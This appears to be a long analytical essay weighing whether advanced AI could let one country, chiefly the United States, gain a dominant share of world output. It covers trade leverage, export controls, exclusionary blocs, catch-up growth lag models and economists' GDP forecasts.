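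Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much bargaining power ASML would have. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large part of the gains from the first company to reach AGI, because it could wait six months and deal with a rival instead. Much of ASML's knowledge is in its employees' heads or on computers that aren't connected to the internet, so he expected that working around the company would take many months. Kokotajlo thought a company with far better AI could buy ASML, or could hire its staff, outbid it for parts and build its own machines in less than six months. ASML's position is much weaker if the leader stays ahead for years, because ASML would have to wait that long for a comparable rival.

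European governments would also find it hard to use ASML against the United States. According to Negele and colleagues, the company depends on American technology, including a laser division in the United States, which exposes it to American export controls. Europe relies on the United States for security, cloud computing and energy.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a broader view of what other countries could sell. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, he advises middle powers, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, to look for whatever stays scarce once AI is abundant. AI might design a new drug, but someone still has to run the trials and build the plant that makes it. His main example is a highly automated robot factory connected to an American AI model. The model suggests a better way to make a part, the factory tries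 it, and sensors send back data on how well it worked. Leicht thinks such a factory may be almost as hard to build as the AI itself, so its owner could earn a large part of the revenue.

Few factories are like this today. Most would need sensors throughout, production lines that can change quickly and workers who can carry out the AI's suggestions. Leicht expects that if a country doesn't modernise its plants, American companies will find it easier to rebuild them in the United States. He is less hopeful about goods that have little to do with AI, such as holidays and handmade products, since tourism rarely exceeds 10% of GDP even in countries known for it. He also concedes that the United States would suffer much less from cutting off its partners than it could if they cut it off. His strategy might keep middle powers prosperous without giving them equal bargaining power.

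### Could the leader manage without its partners?

Davidson imagines the United States reaching more than half of world output and then suddenly ending all trade, with output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. Output would have to double about 1.6 times to recover. That would take 37 years at today's 3% growth, about 19 months if output doubled every year, and less than five months if it doubled every three months.

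A break in trade would leave the American share of world output unchanged only if the United States and the rest of the world lost the same proportion of their output. Suppose the United States starts with 55% of world output. If its output falls to a third of its previous level while the rest of the world's falls to half, its share drops to 45% and it loses its majority. With a starting share of 73%, the same losses would leave it with 64%. A leader with a narrow majority would therefore need to be confident that a break would hurt others at least as much as itself. If Leicht is right about American leverage, it might, but the figures on AI-related exports suggest that the rest of the world would keep much of the physical supply chain.

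Davidson considers a gradual break more plausible, with the leader replacing one import at a time, though this would take longer. If the leader starts with 55% of world output and grows ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else, it needs about 20 years to reach 90%. Its partners would have time to notice and develop their own AI, or they could stop selling it lithography machines before it could make its own. Accelerating growth would shorten the process only if the partners' growth didn't accelerate as well.

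If the leader only threatened to stop trading, its partners might accept a deal that let trade continue but restricted what they could buy. They would have to weigh a slow loss of influence against an immediate collapse in output. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because every AI company in the leading country could profit by selling more than the deal allowed.

American companies could also use their income from AI to buy foreign factories. Davidson assumes four dollars of capital per dollar of output, which would make capital outside the United States worth about $380 trillion. If American companies earned fees equal to 10% of the rest of the world's output and spent them all on this capital, buying it would take 40 years, even if foreigners built nothing new and prices didn't rise. It would take less time if owners sold cheaply, and Leicht worries that they will, because American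 investors already understand how valuable factories could become and many of the owners don't. He cites Prometheus, a company founded by Jeff Bezos, as a buyer that could acquire industrial firms now and put better AI into them later. He wants governments to screen such purchases. Buying foreign factories would raise American income far more than it would raise the American share of world output.

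### Selling AI or withholding it

Blocking AI sales abroad would be expensive. In the example with the square-root formula, keeping AI at home costs the United States about a fifth of the output it would have had with trade. AI companies would lose much more. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's stock market filing. Negele and colleagues cite projections that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which companies would struggle to recover from American customers alone. Davidson adds that Chinese companies might take any business the Americans gave up, in which case the United States would lose the revenue without keeping AI out of foreign factories.

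Other countries can give American AI companies more reason to sell to them. Leicht proposes that these countries build data centres for the companies in return for guaranteed access to any model on sale in the United States. The companies need the computing power, so they would have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions.

Governments can still block exports. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The government cited security, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the models' vulnerabilities (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Leicht points out that one of the models, Fable 5, was unavailable to Americans too, so blocking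 it gave American businesses no advantage. Two weeks later the government partially lifted the ban but kept control over which companies got access (Ruwitch and Simon 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*).

The episode shows that a government can stop AI exports almost overnight, but it is weak evidence that one would do so for years to gain a larger share of world output. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael gave another reason for export controls, which is that they can keep AI companies in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). The longest-running American restrictions are on chips for China, and the government tightened them again in November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Restrictions against one rival are far easier to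 justify than restrictions against everyone, and they leave most of the export market open.

Very fast growth might change what governments want. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* suggests that after large gains from AI, voters may care less about maximising output and more about how it is distributed and whether humans stay in control. A country doubling its output every year or two might give up a fifth of that output more readily than a country growing at 2%. But the same voters might have little interest in dominating the world economy and prefer to spend the gains at home.

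### Would an excluding bloc hold together?

A group of allies could keep most of the benefits of trade by trading with one another and excluding everyone else. But in Davidson's example of 100 people, 26 members of a bloc of 51 could later drop the other 25. Then 14 of those 26 could drop the other 12, and so on until two people were left.

People who foresaw this would choose a different bloc. Suppose everyone has equal economic power, wants above all not to be excluded, and otherwise prefers a smaller bloc. A bloc of two is safe because neither member is a majority. In a bloc of three, two members can drop the third. A bloc of four is safe because dropping anyone would take three members, and those three know that one of them would be dropped next. By the same reasoning, blocs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe. A bloc of 51 is unsafe because 32 of its members could leave and form a safe bloc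 of their own.

The 100 people would therefore form a bloc of 64 and exclude 36. Fear of a later split would make the bloc larger but wouldn't stop it from forming. The larger bloc would also reach 90% of output sooner, because under Davidson's growth equation it would have to grow about 10-fold, compared with 196-fold for a bloc of 51.

Real countries have very unequal economies. Davidson's proposed bloc of the United States and five partners has 50.5% of world output at market exchange rates, and the United States alone has 25%. Once the bloc had outgrown everyone else, the United States and Australia together would have a majority within it and could drop the other members. The five partners could outvote the United States only if they all stayed together, and then only narrowly. If AI had raised the American share in the meantime, they couldn't outvote it even together.

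The EU would take a large risk by joining, unless the shared ideology or binding promises Davidson suggests were enough to reassure it. Its best protection would be to remain the only supplier of something the United States needed, such as lithography machines, but an American government planning to proceed alone would have strong reason to build its own machines first.

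## The case that a delay opens a large but limited gap

Selling AI abroad spreads the gains only to countries that can use it, and poorer countries have usually taken much longer than rich ones to adopt new technology. In 1800, output per head in Britain was about five times Mali's. Today it is about 25 times, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a blog post from a philanthropic funder. Rafael Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), a technical note that accompanies the post, models how AI could open another such gap within decades.

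The argument assumes only that AI speeds up growth in the leading economies for some years and that other countries get the same boost later. The post compares this to two cyclists riding thirty seconds apart. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows, although the follower is still only thirty seconds behind. Once both are going downhill at the same speed, the distance stops growing.

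### When a machine takes over a task

Latham-Proença treats the economy as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it at least as cheaply as a person:

ω × κ × e^(−λt) ≤ w/A

The left-hand side is the cost of using a machine. κ measures how hard the task is to automate, λ is the annual rate at which machine costs fall, and t is the number of years since the wave of automation began. ω represents anything that makes machines more expensive or less useful in a particular country, such as high interest rates, tariffs, unreliable electricity or a shortage of engineers. The right-hand side is the cost of labour, the wage w divided by the worker's productivity A.

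The post gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle the worker costs $65,000, so the robot saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the robot loses $48,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to become worthwhile in Lilongwe. This example exaggerates the usual delay, because workers in poorer countries often produce less per year as well as earning less. For example, accountants' wages differ much more between the two cities than the cost of having an accountant handle one set of accounts does.

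As machine costs fall, machines take over harder and harder tasks. If a few tasks are easy to automate, most are moderately hard, and a few are very hard, the share of tasks done by machines follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain.

Output depends on this share, f:

Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

In this model, machines do some of the tasks and workers do the rest. Every task is necessary, so extra machines are less useful while people still do much of the work. When machines do 40% of tasks, doubling their number raises output by about 32%. At 90% it raises output by about 87%, and at 100% it doubles output. An economy that reinvests a fixed share of its output therefore grows faster as machines take over more of the tasks.

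In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% a year to 18% over 15 years. The 18% comes from a study of AGI scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. To calculate the growth rates in between, Latham-Proença adds 5 percentage points to the starting rate for machines that wear out, assumes that each further tenth of human tasks automated multiplies this total by about 1.13, and then subtracts the 5 points. Growth reaches 7.7% when machines do half of the tasks that people do today, 12.1% when they do three quarters and 18% when they do all of them. He calls this method a shortcut because the production formula alone doesn't imply such a neat relationship.

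### Where the lag comes from

A poorer country faces the same falling machine costs, but machines have to become cheaper still before they are worth using there. Let R be the follower's machine cost relative to its labour cost, divided by the same ratio in the leading country. The lag D is:

D = (1/λ) × ln R = h × log₂ R

Here h is the number of years it takes machine costs to halve. If the follower's ratio is ten times less favourable, costs have to fall by another factor of ten, which takes about 3.3 halvings. If each halving takes three years, the follower lags by about ten years. The lag is the same for every task, so the follower's S-curve has the same shape as the leader's and starts about ten years later.

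The post gives four reasons for the lag, and three fit directly into the formula:

- Machines are expensive, and poorer countries have less money and pay higher interest on loans.
- Low wages reduce the savings from replacing workers.
- Many poorer countries lack the reliable electricity, data, skilled managers and existing factories that make automation pay. A Chinese car plant full of robots can easily add another, but Zambia would first have to build the plant.

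The fourth reason is that farming and mining make up a larger share of output in poorer countries, while AI is better at office work than at physical work. The formula leaves this out because it assumes both countries have the same mix of tasks.

Faster progress shortens the lag. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, a country with a tenfold cost disadvantage would lag by only about five years. The leader's transition would also take half as long. A very fast transition with a very long lag would therefore require an unusually large difference in costs between the two countries.

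### How the gap opens and then stops

Latham-Proença compares two possible paths for the same developing country, which gets the same boost to growth either at the same time as the leading economies or D years later. Everything else is identical, so the difference in income comes entirely from the delay.

Let b(t) be the boost in year t. The first path grows by b(t) more than it would without AI, and the delayed path by b(t − D). Subtracting one from the other and adding up the difference over time gives:

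ln(income without delay / income with delay) = the sum of b over the last D years

Boosts from before then cancel out, because both paths have already had them. The gap widens as long as b(t) is larger than b(t − D). Once the boost has settled at its final level B and the delayed path has reached that level too, the last D years add up to B × D. The gap then stays at:

income without delay / income with delay = e^(BD)

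With B = 16 percentage points and D = 10 years, B × D = 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, and e^1.6 = 4.95. The next table shows the central scenario from start to finish.

| Year | Boost without delay (points) | Boost with a ten-year delay (points) | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.04-fold |
| 10 | 10.2 | 0 | 1.4-fold |
| 15 | 16 | 2.4 | 2.7-fold |
| 20 | 16 | 10.2 | 4.4-fold |
| 25 | 16 | 16 | 4.95-fold |

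Much of the gap opens after the leading economies have finished automating. Between years 15 and 25, their growth rate is no longer rising but is still well above the follower's.

The delayed country also gets much richer. It starts at $4,200 a head, grows at 2.5% a year before the boost, and reaches about $22,000 by year 25. Without the delay, it would have reached about $108,000.

The length of the leader's transition doesn't appear in e^(BD). If automation took 30 years instead of 15, the final gap would be the same but would take until year 40 to open fully. The size of the boost and the length of the lag matter far more:

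| Growth after the transition | One-year lag | Five-year lag | Ten-year lag | Twenty-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% (half of tasks automated) | 1.06 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 12.1% (three quarters automated) | 1.11 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 18% (all automated) | 1.17 | 2.2 | 4.95 | 25 |
| 30% (all automated, faster growth) | 1.32 | 4.1 | 16 | 270 |

Forecasts that don't assume full automation imply a small gap. Global Issues' *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026) cites research estimating that AI will add 0.2% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over a decade at current levels of preparedness, or about 4% if governments make the right preparations. If AI raised the leading country's growth by 0.4 percentage points a year, and other countries got the same boost ten years later, the resulting gap would be about 4%.

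### How long past technologies took to spread

Latham-Proença has more historical evidence for the lag than for the other main inputs. He has no useful estimate of how much of the economy machines will eventually take over, so he assumes they take over all of it and also shows the results for smaller shares. The 15-year transition is a rough judgement. He expects AI research and software to change within a few years and allows about another decade for power, factories, logistics and regulation.

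He bases the lag on Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), which covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It tracks how much each country used a technology relative to the size of its economy, for example by counting telephone lines. The resulting curves have similar shapes but different positions. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country uses it less.

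Latham-Proença sets the model's lag to the difference in adoption time between fast adopters, at the 10th percentile of Comin and Mestieri's estimates, and slow adopters, at the 90th. The model doesn't use the average time for a technology to reach a country after its invention, which was 42 years, because rich countries also had to wait for inventions to become usable.

| Technology | Year of invention | Years to reach fast adopters | Years to reach slow adopters | Difference |
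|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 58 | 171 | 113 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 16 | 71 | 55 |
| Cars | 1885 | 6 | 65 | 59 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The three digital technologies suggest a lag of six to eight years. He adds a few more years because countries also differ in how much they use a technology once it arrives. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used technologies only 47% as intensively as Western ones, on average. Newer inventions reached poorer countries sooner, but the gap in how intensively countries used them was wider. Western incomes rose from 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and these two trends together account for about three quarters of that increase.

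More recent data are more encouraging. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the study to 31 technologies and found that developing countries had caught up with advanced economies in how intensively they used 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. For 4G, their intensity of use was about 35% higher. But these figures count the people a network covers, whether or not they use it for work. Developing countries still used the internet only about 44% as intensively as advanced economies.

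Generative AI has followed a similar pattern so far. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced over 70% of global traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used generative AI in early 2026, and that the gap was widening. Microsoft counts anyone who used such a product during the period, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses one all day at work.

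Robots and automated factories may spread more like electricity than like mobile phones. Even recent equipment has spread slowly. The estimates from Fink and colleagues imply that slow adopters got solar power 26 years after fast adopters, and wind power 20 years after. A 25-year lag in the central scenario would open a 55-fold gap. But if machine costs halved every three years, the follower would lag that long only if its cost ratio were over 300 times less favourable than the leader's. Latham-Proença considers lags of 15 or 20 years a real possibility.

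Past lags in adoption also involved technologies with ordinary payoffs. If AI made growth explosive, countries would have far more reason to adopt it quickly, and AI could itself remove some obstacles. The Coefficient Giving post describes a hypothetical Nigerian chemical plant that uses AI to make up for a lack of chemical engineers. AI wouldn't give the plant reliable electricity or cheaper loans, though.

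### Applying the formula to a close rival

Latham-Proença's model covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. He counts China among the leading economies, so he doesn't estimate how far one leading economy could get ahead of another. But e^(BD) depends only on the size of the boost and the length of the lag, so the formula can be extended to a close rival.

Suppose one country leads, every other economy gets the same boost one year later, and all of them would otherwise grow at the same rate. If the boost adds 16 percentage points to annual growth, the leader's output rises by about 17% relative to everyone else's (e^0.16 ≈ 1.17). By the share formula, that lifts a 25% share of world output to about 28%. The share stops rising a year after the leader completes its transition.

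If every other economy were ten years behind, the leader's share would rise to about 62%, more than the majority Davidson's argument requires. But reaching 90% would take a lag of about 21 years.

It is more realistic to assume that some countries would lag further behind than others. The poorer countries in the model produce about $23 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of world output at market exchange rates. If they are ten years behind while China and the rich countries are one year behind, the leader's share of world output rises from 25% to about 33%. Even if the poorer countries' share fell to zero, the leader would have only about 35%. A large gap between rich and poor countries therefore does little to make one country dominant, because most output outside the leader comes from economies that could follow it closely.

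A leader could also extend a rival's lag by making machines more expensive for it. Under the lag formula, each doubling of the rival's costs lengthens the lag by the time machine costs take to halve. If machine costs halve every three years, restrictions that double the rival's costs put it three years further behind, which widens the gap by a factor of about 1.6. If costs halve every year, the same restrictions add only one year.

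### Followers that never complete the transition

Commenting on a draft of the Coefficient Giving post, Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the AGI Growth Atlas, objected that a fixed lag doesn't match what happened in most poor countries. Much of the world still hasn't fully adopted electricity or the effective use of computers, generations after they arrived. The few countries that did catch up usually started with low-wage exports and reinvested their earnings in machines. Andersen argued that AI could close this route by automating the low-wage work.

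In his reply, the author largely accepts this. He writes that expecting even Mali to reach American levels of automation is "probably too optimistic", because conflict, weak institutions or poor infrastructure could permanently lower its growth. He left this out to keep the model simple, and says that including it would strengthen his case for helping poorer countries catch up.

The gap would have no limit if the follower permanently automated fewer tasks than the leader. Suppose the follower automates only three quarters of the tasks that people do today. In the model, its growth settles at 12.1% while the leader's settles at 18%. The gap then grows by about 6% a year, doubling about every 12 years. The gap would never settle at e^(BD), even if both countries started at the same time.

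Andersen's objection is much stronger for Mali than for China, Germany or Japan, which have already industrialised and have the factories and engineers to use new machines. These three countries would stay at a lower level of automation only if something kept them for decades from using the best AI or building enough machines.

The gap could also close. If the boost to growth is temporary, the leader slows down first, and the follower then grows faster than the leader until it has received the full boost too. Poorer countries might also grow faster than the leaders after the transition. The post argues that this would happen only if growth came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, whereas much of the gain during the transition depends on expensive machines that someone owns.

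### Why accelerating growth removes the limit

The gap stops widening because the leader's growth rate stops rising. In this model, growth depends on the share of tasks that machines do, which can't go above 100%. A larger economy grows no faster than a smaller one with the same level of automation. In Davidson's equation, by contrast, growth keeps rising as the economy gets larger.

Latham-Proença accepts that automated research could keep growth accelerating after machines do every task. The boost would then have no final level B. At any moment, the gap equals the factor by which the boost has multiplied the leader's output over the last D years, so it widens as long as growth accelerates. With a lag of one year, the gap would be twofold if the boost alone doubled the leader's output every year, and 16-fold if it doubled output every three months.

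When growth levels off, the gap is again limited to a factor of e^(BD), but with a much larger B. If output doubled every three months for long enough, even a one-year lag would raise the leader's share from 25% to about 84%.

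## The case that national shares would change slowly

The large gaps in Davidson's and Latham-Proença's models come from growth far above anything rich countries have experienced. Many economists expect AI to add at most one or two percentage points to annual growth, and some expect less than a tenth of a point. If they are right, a country could lead in AI for decades without its share of world output changing much, even if no other country benefited. Some of them think AI will become very capable but still expect the economy to change slowly, because output also depends on people, materials and institutions that AI doesn't speed up.

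### Estimates of AI's effect on GDP

The Council of Economic Advisers collected eight estimates of how much AI will raise the level of GDP, ranging from about 1% to 45%. One of the lowest is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) sets out its steps. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of American work tasks that AI could affect and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI cuts the labour cost of each automated task by 27%. Labour is only part of the cost of production, so productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade. Extra investment brings the rise in GDP to between 0.9% and 1.6%.

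The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, also uses the 23% figure. The figure comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, so it is weak evidence about what newer AI systems can profitably do. But even if firms automated every task that Acemoglu counts as exposed to AI, productivity would rise by only about 3%. His estimate is low mainly because he assumes that AI will leave four fifths of tasks untouched and bring moderate savings on the rest.

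The highest estimate, 45%, comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, a figure they took partly from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and then calculated how the gains would spread between industries. Because their estimate depends on that assumption, it is not independent evidence that AI will have a large effect.

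| Estimate | Rise in GDP | Period | US share of world output if only the US gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | 25.2–25.3% |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 years | 25.3% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | 26.3% |
| BIS | 20–45% | 10 years | 29–33% |

Later work has raised some of these numbers. In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to American labour productivity growth. In 2025 it raised the top of the range to 1.3 points for the countries best placed to benefit. Penn Wharton's 2025 projection puts the total gain at only 3.7% by 2075.

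*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, gives the widest recent range of estimates for AI's effect on GDP. It models three scenarios without saying how likely each one is. In 2030, American GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15% a year. A 32% gain that no other country shared would raise the American share of world output only to about 31% by 2030. The growth rate matters more than the size of the gain by 2030. If the United States kept growing at 15% a year and everyone else at 3%, its share would reach 90% in about 27 years.

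Other countries would gain too. The OECD's 2025 study puts the gains in several other large rich economies at up to 50% below those in the United States and Britain. Suppose AI adds 1.3 points a year to American growth and half as much everywhere else. The American economy would then grow 0.65 points a year faster than the rest of the world because of AI, and its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 26% after ten years.

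### Effects so far

AI has already changed what Americans spend money on, but it has had much less effect on how much the country produces. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the boom in building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which make households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%.

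The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending on data centres and their contents was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which add to other countries' GDP. At current exchange rates, 1% of American GDP is about $330 billion, or 0.3% of all other countries' combined output. By that rough measure, the building boom has raised foreign output by about the same percentage as American output. The rest of the US trade deficit shrank over the same period, so the net gain abroad was probably smaller.

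The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and said this seemed to rule out the lowest forecasts. But Acemoglu and Penn Wharton were estimating how much more productive AI would make the economy. Spending on data centres raises GDP while they are being built, even if no one later uses them productively. In Furman's simulation, most of the gain disappears if the spending and share prices fall back.

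Productivity is the better test, and so far AI's effect on it is hard to see. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that the effect appears small and that the recent pickup in productivity probably began for other reasons. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, in an interview reported by the Chinese outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*).

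He also said he expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. An extra percentage point of growth would be a major success by historical standards. If the United States sustained the extra point for 20 years and no other country gained any, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 29%.

Small effects today don't rule out large ones later. In the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027, so an economy at the start of the extreme path would look much like today's.

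### Why a powerful technology might add little

Americans' average income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Over that time they adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet, and none of these permanently changed the growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones draws on this record. An ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

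*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that production depends on "weak links", steps that hold back everything else. If a company can design a new engine in an hour but needs two years to test it, faster design hardly helps. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these steps, so the large gains come late.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AI provides an unlimited supply of some inputs while the supply of everything else stays fixed. Output is then multiplied by:

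(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of total costs previously spent on the inputs AI now supplies. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can use more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. If σ is zero, the economy can't substitute at all, just as extra wheels can't make up for a missing engine. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

| Share of inputs that AI supplies without limit | Output if σ = 0.2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
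|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by 2% at most in this table. Jones also calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19%, which matches the formula's result when σ is 0.2. A 19% gain spread over 20 years would add less than one percentage point to annual growth. If only the United States gained, its share of world output would rise to about 28%.

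With σ at 0.5, the same change would double output and raise the American share to 40%. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1. The case for slow change is therefore much stronger if the economy can't easily substitute plentiful inputs for scarce ones, and nobody has measured how easily it could do so if half of its inputs became almost free.

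The formula also treats the other inputs as fixed, which is reasonable for land but not for factories. A country with abundant AI could build more of whatever was scarce, as long as people or machines could build it.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the weak-links idea to American history. It finds that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people doing the same kinds of tasks. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people to these faster-improving machines. The benefit of each move builds up over years, which is another reason to expect gradual change.

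Jones and Tonetti's results still vary widely with their assumptions. The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports one result from the paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, where the machines for every task improve as quickly as computer chips have. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers may change.

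### How quickly institutions can change

Some of the weak links are rules and habits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. Two of them compared it to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

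Their main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years because regulators need to know whether it is safe. A hundred times as many candidate drugs wouldn't produce a hundred times as many treatments if the number of trials stayed the same. They also point to resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and to bans on legal advice from AI.

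Kapoor and colleagues don't think these obstacles are permanent. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work faster. Institutions could therefore slow or speed up changes in national shares. If every country takes 20 years to reorganise its hospitals, courts and offices, a rival that gets the best AI two years late loses very little. But if one country reforms quickly and the others don't, it could grow faster than them for a long time, even if another country invented the AI.

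The argument is strongest for services such as health care, law and education, where many people have to change how they work. It is weaker for a robot factory that mostly builds more robot factories. Such a factory needs land, power and permits, but it doesn't need millions of people to change their routines. A government seeking economic dominance could also exempt strategic industries from the usual rules.

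Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research, a step that many forecasts of explosive progress rely on. They think AI does much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer systems.

### An economy of agents compared with an economy of tools

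Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, asked how much growth depends on whether AI replaces people or only helps them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) models two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them, so the human population still limits how fast new ideas appear. In "Agent World", AI can do people's work at least as well as they can, and firms can make more copies of it whenever they have the computing power.

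Sytsma ran the model many times with different assumptions. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. A few runs with extremely fast growth pulled up that average, and the median advantage was 2.6 points. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, because the agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

Sytsma compares two futures for one economy, not two countries. The 3.8-point gap would apply between countries only if one used autonomous agents for 20 years while all the others used AI only as a tool. That country's share of world output would rise from 25% to about 42%, or to 36% with the median advantage of 2.6 points.

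A steady 3.8-point advantage would make one economy about 2.1 times as large as the other after 20 years. Sytsma gives higher ratios for 2045 of 3, 3.6 and nearly 4 in different parts of the report. The average ratio can be higher than the average growth rate implies because Agent World ends up at least thousands of times larger in some runs.

In those extreme runs, where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World's growth advantage reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045. At that rate, a country would go from 25% to 50% of world output in about five years. Replacing only some researchers brings much smaller gains. The average therefore combines many runs in which national shares would change slowly with a few in which they could change very quickly.

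### Forecasts for rapid AI progress

Models depend on their authors' assumptions, so it is useful to know what economists expect, all things considered. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

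The median economist surveyed expects the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, which is above most official forecasts but close to recent growth. Economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the survey, adds that robots can do every task in an autonomous factory.

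Even in that world, the median economist forecasts growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. By 2050 the economy would be 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast. The AI experts' median for the same scenario is 5.3%. The next table shows how the American share would change if these rates lasted 20 years and the rest of the world grew at 3.1%, the IMF's forecast for world growth in 2026.

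| Forecast for the late 2040s | US growth | US share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | 23% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 26% |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 5.3% | 34% |
| Economists' high forecast, rapid AI progress | 7.0% | 41% |
| AI experts' high forecast, rapid AI progress | 9.3% | 52% |

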